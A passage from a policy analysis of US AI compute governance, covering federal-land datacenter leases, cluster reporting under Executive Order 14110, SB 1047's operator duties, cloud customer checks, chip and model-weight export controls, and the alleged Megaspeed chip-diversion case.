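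Security measures at a federal site, by contrast, protect only the copy of the weights held there. A thief who could not steal the weights from that site might take them from a private datacenter holding another copy. The order's wording could support a duty to secure weights "developed" at the site wherever they were held, but the lease would have needed to make that explicit.

The departments could also weaken these terms, because they had to impose them only as far as their legal powers allowed and only where doing so was consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest.

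### If a tenant trained the model

The order let different companies own the infrastructure, operate it and do the work at the site, which suited the industry. But the evaluation condition applied to "non-Federal parties" that owned or operated the datacenter, and the order defined those parties as companies that had contracted with one of the two departments. The condition would not have covered a developer that only rented capacity from such a company.

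If a campus organised like Abilene had been built on federal land, Crusoe would probably have signed the lease and the memorandum, and OpenAI might have signed neither. Crusoe had no model of its own, so to keep its promise it would have needed a matching clause in its lease to Oracle, and Oracle would have needed one in its contract with OpenAI. The order did not expressly require such clauses, although the departments could have insisted on them or made the developer sign directly. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so the lack of a requirement would have mattered most for developers without such agreements.

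The order also did not provide for a bad test result. It set no pass mark and gave no one the power to stop a training run. Even if the institute had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the order did not require the developer to delay release. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do and does not bind them in court. The order did call for regulations with penalties, but those were to protect computing hardware.

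The departments' main sanction would have been to end the lease, if its terms allowed that. Eviction would have hurt Crusoe and its lenders most, while OpenAI could have kept the model's weights and run them elsewhere. A clause suspending the use of the site for one model would have been better targeted, but would still have stopped the model only there. The evaluation would mainly have given the government early warning of a danger, and officials would have needed some other law, or persuasion, to act on it.

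### Revocation and a test based on size

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025).

By then the Energy Department had moved away from Biden's conditions. In April its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and kept the goal of starting operation by the end of 2027. It cited Trump's January order on removing barriers to AI instead of Biden's order. The lease terms it suggested dealt with costs, liabilities and electricity rules. The department was still gathering information a week after Biden's deadline for inviting proposals. It invited proposals for Oak Ridge in September and for Paducah in November, when the conditions on models no longer applied.

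Trump's order favours projects mainly by size. It defines a datacenter project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. A project qualifies for federal help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 MW of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Any datacenter that meets the definition appears to qualify through its power demand alone, so the $500 million threshold matters more for supporting projects such as chip factories and power plants.

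The help can include loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews. The order requires no commitments about models in return. Its 100 MW threshold is five times the one in the Sanders moratorium bill and has the opposite effect, since builders benefit from exceeding it.

### What federal leases require in late 2026

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the fullest public account of the current lease terms. The department negotiates the final lease with each company, so a signed lease could contain additional terms.

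| Subject | Biden's order | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the site | Plan for frontier training work | Description of how customers will use the datacenter, and who they are |
| Security | Government-selected standards that cover model weights | Applicant's own plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, which the department can revise |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
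| Investors | Reports on money behind the site and its models, with power to exclude investors | Majority US ownership and disclosure of foreign ties, with power to exclude participants |
| Energy | Enough new clean power to match use hour by hour | New generation of any kind, or a plan to work with a new project nearby |

When scoring applications, the department gives the most weight to what the government will earn and whether the applicant can pay for the project. The project plan, which includes the security plan, is one of the two least important factors. Applicants must also explain what they will do if a planned customer leaves, but this requirement is meant to protect the project's finances.

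Even so, the Oak Ridge terms would give a future administration some control over who uses the site. The leaseholder cannot sublet without written approval, which the department may refuse for any justifiable reason. The department can also demand more security measures during the lease and end it if serious risks remain. Officials could use these powers to insist on better protection for model weights, or refuse a sublease until the developer agreed to testing. Refusing a sublease might not work on a developer that buys computing time from a cloud company, because that developer may not need one.

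In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky. The energy company NextEra will build and own the campus's power supply. The private investment exceeds $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. The announcement details the planned gas generation and battery storage but names no AI developer. The department announced a similar project in Ohio in March and chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

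The armed forces are leasing land too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers on Three Alaska Bases* reports that the Army chose companies for exclusive negotiations over sites in Texas and Utah. The same magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reports that the Air Force offered leases of up to 50 years at five bases in October 2025. Each project had to be worth more than $500 million and need at least 100 MW, according to MeriTalk, similar to the size thresholds in Trump's order. The Department of the Air Force must charge at least fair market value, and its request describes the purpose as private commercial use. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the datacenters will not primarily serve military needs.

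### How far a landlord's power reaches

The strongest argument for lease conditions is that companies agree to them. A company that objected to model testing could decline the site, which makes a lease condition easier to defend than a similar demand in a city permit. Lenders can also read the terms before they commit money, and a builder cannot later complain that the rules changed halfway through construction. Biden needed no new statute, because both departments already had legal power to lease land.

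Federal land also gives the government bargaining power. Local zoning rules do not apply to part of the Oak Ridge land, and the administration is using federal land partly to overcome local opposition (SEJ, *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers*, 2026). If more communities block datacenters, these sites will become more attractive, and companies may accept stricter conditions to get them.

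But companies can build elsewhere, and Biden's lease conditions could bind only those that chose federal land. His 2023 order on AI safety had required developers to report wherever they trained. Abilene shows how much a company can build without federal land. Companies can also turn down federal land for ordinary commercial reasons. No one planned to bid for the land at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee by the 29 May deadline, according to Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Demanding safety terms would make such refusals more likely.

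The government could apply the same conditions to more projects by attaching them to its loans and grants. Trump's order makes that support available to qualifying projects on private land, and a future president could require model evaluations in return. But companies that can easily raise money elsewhere, including some of the largest builders, could avoid the conditions by declining the support.

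Biden's conditions were easy to revoke partly because no signed lease contained them. A signed lease would have bound the company even after Trump revoked the order, although his officials could have chosen not to enforce it. Long leases also make the conditions harder to restore. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reports that the Energy Department expects initial operating periods of ten years or more at its Idaho site, and the Air Force offers up to 50. A later president could not simply add an evaluation duty to one of these leases without the company's consent. Congress could still impose one by statute, and the Oak Ridge terms already require leaseholders to follow all applicable laws.

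## Duties to report large clusters and to know who rents them

Biden's earlier order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, applied regardless of who owned the land, but it only required companies to report information. Section 4.2 covered both companies that trained very large models and companies that held very large clusters.

### Two triggers in one order

The duty on developers began at 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even the lower threshold.

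The reporting duty applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI, housed in a single datacenter and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Chips must exchange data quickly to work efficiently on one large training run, so the networking test separated training clusters from large collections of ordinary servers.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities in a model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report only its existence, location and total computing power.

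The Commerce Department first gathered this information through a mandatory survey of developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the single-datacenter condition, so several linked buildings could count as one cluster. The department left biological models to a separate survey.

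A company that exceeded either threshold, or planned to within six months, would email the department a notice every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would list plans up to 15 October. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below both thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop sending notices.

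The topics the rule listed for these questions all concerned models, so a company that only owned chips would have had little to say about most of them. But a developer with its own large cluster would have faced questions about its training plans even if no single run reached 10^26. The cluster trigger could therefore have covered some experiments that a threshold on individual runs leaves out.

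The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the reporting thresholds, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. With 15 companies, that is about two months' work for one employee at each. The duty was light partly because its legal basis was narrow. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. Officials could have asked a developer about an alarming test result, but they could not have used the rule to stop the training run.

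### How the two lines fit together

On the same assumption as before, that chips reach 40% of their peak speed, a cluster exactly at the line would perform as follows:

- working speed = 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- time to 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster threshold therefore covers hardware that could reach the model threshold in about a month. With the chips used at Abilene, a cluster would meet it at about 40,000 chips and 120 MW of site power, six times the 20 MW threshold in the moratorium bill. The proposed rule did not specify which arithmetic precision to count. If 8-bit operations counted, about 20,000 of those chips would meet the cluster threshold.

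Each trigger covers cases that the other misses. A cluster with half the threshold speed would not have to be reported, but a training run on it could pass the model threshold in 58 days, and the developer would then have to report the run. The owner of a cluster far above the speed threshold would have to report it even if it were used only to serve customers.

A run of 29 days is also much shorter than the gap between reports. Suppose a developer decided on 16 April to start a run on a cluster at the reporting threshold. Training could finish in mid-May, but the next notice wouldn't be due until 15 July, and answers to the department's questions might not arrive until mid-August. The six-month forecast helps only if the developer plans that far ahead and reports its plans honestly.

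Clusters give more warning, because nobody can buy and install 40,000 chips in a month. If the rule had been in force at Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster because it owns the chips, and OpenAI would have reported any training run over 10^26 operations. Crusoe and Lancium would probably have reported nothing. Building 1 alone exceeds the reporting threshold, at about 1.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Oracle would have had to report it by 15 April 2025, five months before the building was in full operation. The report would have come more than three years too late to influence the local approval, but early enough to ask who would train models there.

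President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The Commerce Department had not finalised the September rule for carrying it out. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service describes its oversight as voluntary, without licences or advance approval. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could require the reports again without a new law from Congress.

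### California's duties on operators

California's legislature wanted operators to check their customers as well. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put most of its duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who operated a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second with networking over 100 Gbit/s. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures to:

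- record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the compute;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses that the customer connected from, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

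The bill required operators to have a shutdown switch but did not say when to use it, even though operators would know less than developers about who depended on a model. Developers, by contrast, had to write down the conditions for shutting down their own models and consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. An operator would probably have waited for a court order, which the Attorney General could seek.

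The phrase "enough compute to train" was also hard to apply, because it depends on how long the customer rents. A customer renting a sixth of a cluster at the threshold could train a model requiring 10^26 operations in six months, yet the operator might see only a medium-sized account. Operators whose clusters were all below the threshold had no duty to check any customers.

The fines for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm could owe 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, which would be at least $10 million for a newly trained covered model. A $50,000 fine would hardly matter to a cloud company with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though the threat of an injunction might.

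Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Those objections apply to any compute threshold, including the one that decided when operators had to check a customer, but he did not object to the checks themselves. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, places its safety duties on developers, not operators.

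### Identifying foreign cloud customers

The federal government had meanwhile proposed its own checks, limited to foreign customers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. The checks were originally aimed at hackers who rent American servers under false names and move on before investigators can trace them. Executive Order 14110 extended their scope to the training of large AI models.

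Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses from all customers, then verify the identity of foreign customers. For a company, they would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. US resellers would have the same duties, and providers would have to demand similar checks from foreign resellers.

A provider would also have to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security around the weights. It would be due within 15 days of the deal, or of the provider learning of it. With that deadline, officials could have known about a 29-day run before it ended, which the quarterly system could not guarantee.

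In one example from the Department of Commerce, an American company trains a model for a foreign company on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training would have to report, but the building's owner would not. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts would still count as having "knowledge" of them. A deal could also become reportable partway through, if changes in training gave the provider reason to believe that the model would meet the conditions.

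The penalties were far heavier than California's. They came from the law on international economic emergencies, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. On a $100 million training contract, the fine could reach $200 million.

The scheme had two large gaps. It excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer might avoid it by renting from a subsidiary abroad. And until the department set its own technical conditions, the executive order covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign developer could have trained on a cluster half that size for two months without triggering a report.

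AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Trump rescinded the order behind the training reports. The customer checks rest on a separate order, which he signed on 19 January 2021, so his administration could still finish that part of the rule.

### What an operator can learn about a tenant

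Both sets of customer checks depend on how much an operator can find out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers, the companies that supply large-scale computing, could serve as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. They propose that providers secure the model weights and data on their machines, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access.

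The amount of compute is the easiest thing for a provider to verify, because its bills show how many chips a customer had and for how long. The provider can estimate the total computation the customer could have done by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and a realistic rate of use. If a customer rented 50,000 of the Abilene chips for 30 days, the estimate at 40% use would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The customer could have done one reportable run, ten smaller ones or none, so the estimate is more useful for ruling out a reportable run than for proving one.

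To tell these cases apart, the provider has to look at how the machines are running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns between them and little traffic to the outside. Six commercial providers indicated in interviews that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

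| Information | Examples | What it helps to establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment, internet address | Identity | Often, with false details |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Upper limit on compute, rough type of work | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between servers | Type and amount of work | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
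| Chip readings | How busy the processors and memory are | Type and amount of work | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | Which model, which data, which tests | Providers do not normally see it |

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite research at MIT in which classifiers identified ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using readings from more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers vary much more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent company to the government. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking this against the readings, and investigating any mismatch.

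The paper's most confident claims are about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. Reinforcement learning has since made classification harder, because much of its computation looks like inference when measured from inside the chips.

A provider would have to read a customer's code and data to learn which model the customer is training, whether the data include dangerous biology, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Cloud contracts generally do not allow this. Checks built into chips might one day let a customer prove one of these facts without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 no one had shown that this worked for large commercial training jobs.

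The same limit affects shutdowns. A provider can easily cut off an account, which is what SB 1047 required, but it cannot pick out one dangerous model among several without inspecting what the customer is running. If a developer trained a new model and served its existing customers from the same cluster, the provider might have to stop both.

### Developers that own their clusters

Customer checks apply only when a developer uses another company's machines, but Google and Meta train on their own. Under SB 1047, a developer with its own cluster would have had no customer to identify, and any report on its workload would have come from the developer itself.

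Heim and colleagues accept that such companies have unusually strong reasons to misreport, and that close financial ties between a developer and its cloud provider create the same incentive. They propose inspections, whistleblower protection, licences for providers and, where necessary, limits on these partnerships. They would also count a company's use of its own machines as compute provision, so that having no customers would not exempt it from the rules.

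The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 handled this case better than customer checks do, because it applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, whether or not they rented it out. Officials would at least have known where the machines were and how fast they were, and could have compared that with the runs the developer reported. They would still have needed inspectors to verify the reports, and the September rule did not provide for any.

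Oracle is formally independent of OpenAI, but it has committed about $40 billion to chips for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, so it would have little reason to accuse OpenAI of hiding a training run. An identity check there would be pointless because OpenAI is already well known. These checks are more useful for unfamiliar customers, such as a shell company that suddenly wants 40,000 chips.

### Customers' privacy

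EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, objected to an early version of SB 1047 because operators would have collected personal information and kept records for seven years, with no clear limits on when officials could demand the records or order a shutdown. The version that passed partly met this concern. It let operators ask companies for corporate contact details instead of an employee's and removed a proposed state agency from those who could request records, but it did not require a warrant.

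The federal cloud rule raised a bigger problem because it would have covered much more than AI, including free trials and services that only speed up websites. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department it had "grave concerns" about the effects on users who want to keep sensitive personal and commercial information private.

A compute threshold would address most of these problems. Heim and colleagues would check only customers with enough compute for frontier AI, who are few and almost all large companies, and would let providers keep most records to themselves unless they suspected a violation. A small business renting a web server would be unaffected. Trade secrets are a harder problem, since a detailed record of how a developer uses its chips could help a competitor or a foreign spy. The Commerce Department called the information covered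 by its September proposal "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

Foreign customers may also distrust any scheme in which American companies report on them to the American government, and could take their business elsewhere. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information.

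### Splitting the work

A customer could stay under a threshold by dividing its work among providers, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. The sites would not need to be linked, because the customer could train for 15 days on one provider's cluster, copy the unfinished weights to another and train for 15 more. If both clusters were exactly at the 10^20 line, each provider would see about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the reporting threshold, but the finished model would have taken more than 10^26. Training on many sites at once is technically harder, but it would also hide the total.

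Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to hide it, and few companies have clusters large enough to take a share. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this argument holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a developer that needed only 1.5 × 10^26 could split the run between two providers.

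Their more useful reply is that providers should watch how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it has done. In the 15-day example, both providers would see a customer using 10^20 FLOP/s of capacity, enough to justify asking questions before the total reaches any threshold. Providers could also share information about large customers, but they would need a way to do so without revealing trade secrets or breaking competition law.

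Splitting a training run between two cloud providers would not have freed an American developer from its own reporting duty under the September rule, which applied to the whole run wherever it took place. To avoid reporting, the developer would have had to hide the run illegally, and both providers' billing records could later have been used as evidence. A company organised abroad had no such duty. The government would have depended on the cloud providers' reports to learn about its training, and each provider might have had too little information to know that it should file one.

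## Export controls on chips, datacenters and model weights

A foreign developer has no duty to report its training to the US government, but it usually needs American chips for it. Export controls make use of that dependence. A seller needs a licence to send a controlled chip to a restricted country, and the Commerce Department can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology, including Nvidia chips from Taiwan.

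Since 2022 the US government has extended export controls from chips to foreign datacenters and, briefly, to model weights. None of these controls would have applied to the Abilene datacenter, because selling chips to Oracle for use in Texas is not an export.

### Speed limits and the chips that followed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. It wanted to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

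A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The processing score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Two of Nvidia's chips show the scale:

- A100 (2020): 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100 (2022): 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips without changing the processors. Its A800 and H800, made for China, exchanged data at 400 GB/s and needed no licence. Slower connections make large training runs less efficient but still possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

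Commerce closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. To stop buyers from assembling the same power from many smaller chips, it added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now apply to chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

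Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, just under both thresholds for the second tier. It had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which matters more for running a model than for pre-training one. The rule had restricted training more than inference, but reinforcement learning has since blurred the distinction between them.

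With a published speed limit, sellers know which chips they may ship, but designers can also build chips to stay just under the limit. The Sanders moratorium bill avoids that problem by setting no minimum speed in its export clause, but the clause therefore covers almost all computing hardware.

### Approving a foreign datacenter in advance

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including the Gulf states. A company planning a large site there now risked finishing the building and then failing to get permission for the chips. In October 2024, Commerce introduced a scheme to address this risk (Federal Register, 2024). It could approve a datacenter once, and suppliers could then ship chips there without a licence for each order. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not take part.

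Applicants had to provide much more than a local planning office would ask for:

- current and potential customers;
- business ties to companies on US blacklists;
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting;
- the network's design and suppliers;
- how much compute each intended use would need.

The host country's government also had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the application. They could make approval conditional on inspections, a ban on admitting people who worked for blacklisted organisations, and set limits on the compute rented to customers of concern.

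The duties continued after the chips arrived. Every six months the operator had to report its stock of chips, how it was using its compute, who its customers were, and what they used the compute for. It also had to report any material change promptly. Biden's order on leasing federal land had no express duty of that kind.

These reports came closer to describing a cluster's workload than anything American law requires of Abilene. But a 29-day training run that began on 1 January would have appeared in a report not due until 15 July. Officials could visit and examine the records sooner, but only if they had some reason to look.

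The conditions could also lapse without any change at the datacenter. If Commerce stopped requiring a licence for a type of chip, a datacenter that had received those chips under special conditions no longer had to follow the conditions. This makes sense for a rule about where chips may go, but it is fragile as a safety measure, because an old chip can still do harm after a faster one replaces it at the top of the control list.

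### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted or capped most sales according to where the buyer was located and headquartered.

Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify that they would not rent companies from elsewhere enough compute to train a model over the rule's weights threshold. Commerce would normally refuse licences for China and the other embargoed countries. Everyone else faced limits, expressed as totals of the processing score. The conversions below use the H100 and the same 40% rate of use as before.

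| Buyer outside the allied group | Limit on total score | In H100s | Time to 10^26 FLOP as one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer making small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| All ordinary licences for one country | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 59 days |
| The same, if its government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One approved national operator in one country | 5.06 billion by 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

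A country's ordinary three-year allocation would have filled less than half of Building 1 at Abilene. If one company had held all those chips, it could still have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months. Commerce was trying to keep these countries behind the frontier, and it set the limits for approved operators about a year behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need. The limit for late 2026 works out to about 270,000 H100s, just over a quarter of Abilene's capacity.

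Companies from the allied group could seek a single approval covering datacenters in most of the world. They could place up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the group, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An approved company had to tell the Commerce Department about a new datacenter 180 days before shipping chips to it. On Abilene's schedule, that notice would have been due around December 2024, after construction had started but nine months before the first building was fully operating.

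The Bureau of Industry and Security also noted that different companies may own a datacenter, guard it, own its chips and use them. The rule required the owner of the chips to apply, and if another company operated them, that company needed approval too. At a foreign campus organised like Abilene, the duty would have fallen on Oracle, and OpenAI would have appeared in the reports as a customer.

### Weights above 10^26 FLOP

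The Diffusion Rule was the first US export rule to control model weights. A company needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model that took 10^26 or more operations to train. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as a workable proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The case for controlling weights separately is that they are far easier to move than chips. Smuggling 50,000 chips takes trucks, warehouses and false paperwork, but a thief who copies the weights once can send them anywhere and keep them for good. The Commerce Department would therefore normally refuse licences for buyers outside the allied group. Companies from the group could store weights in most countries without a licence if they met security standards. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject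 to US rules.

It did not restrict answering questions from foreign users over the internet. A Brazilian bank could have used the model through an American server, and a rival developer could have trained its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

The rule exempted published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not inhibit their publication in any way. The bureau gave three reasons for the exemption: it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and it thought open weights helped small companies and safety researchers enough to outweigh the danger for now.

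Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them, so the level at which controls applied would have risen as open models improved. Developers could also have privately trained an open model further without a licence, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or, if higher, a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model. If matching it took 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could have added 10^26, as much as the threshold itself.

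A developer would have needed a licence to sell that Brazilian bank a copy of a powerful closed model, and would probably not have got one. Yet the exemption would have let it publish the same weights to the whole world, including China, without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, finds no clearly viable solution, because nobody can recall published weights and American courts have long protected code as speech. The exemption was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but it would have been hard to defend once a developer published a model that the government considered dangerous.

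No company ever had to comply with the control on model weights, because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule days before compliance was to begin on 15 May 2025. Jeffery Kessler, the head of export controls, told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Commerce issued guidance on chip diversion the same day and promised a replacement rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

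### Sales to China and the Gulf

After the rescission, the administration dealt with the largest buyers on a more individual basis. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, then in July said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has a processing score almost seven times that of the H20.

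A Commerce rule of January 2026 expressed that decision as numerical limits. Officials would consider licences for China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is within both limits, but the newer Blackwell chips, including those at Abilene, are not. An independent American laboratory had to confirm each chip's performance, and sales to China could not exceed half of the volume sold to American customers. Buyers also needed procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. H200 sales still needed case-by-case approval in early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

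In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Measured by 16-bit speed, each company's allowance equals about 88,000 H100s. That is well above the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a whole country, although the rule would have allowed an approved operator more. Officials can fit the terms of such a deal to a particular site, but outsiders find those terms harder to check than a published formula, and the next buyer cannot predict them.

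### Megaspeed

Controls on chips work only if the chips stay with the approved buyer, which is why Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, has drawn so much attention. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

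Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both may be true, because Nvidia sells many chips through companies that build them into servers, and a customer that Nvidia no longer deals with directly can still buy from those companies.

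On 8 December 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, accusing him of diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf (Associated Press, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). The indictment concerns about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that Shao's companies concealed the real customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military, and that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real machines had left for China (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). These claims have not yet been tested in court.

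If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the alleged total would buy about 67,000 H100-class chips. Running as a single cluster at 40% utilization, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. There is no evidence that one buyer received them all, and some chips that reach China go to smaller users. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that blacklisted Chinese universities have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records.

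The Diffusion Rule would have made the early purchases easier to notice. Singapore was not in the allied group, so Megaspeed would have needed licences or approval as an operator, and its purchases would have counted against a limit. The older rules relied more on sellers to notice suspicious customers. But a company could still have lied in its application, and the alleged use of replicas suggests that an inspector who only counts machines can be deceived.

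### The defence bill and remote access

Megaspeed has helped to revive chip legislation in Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

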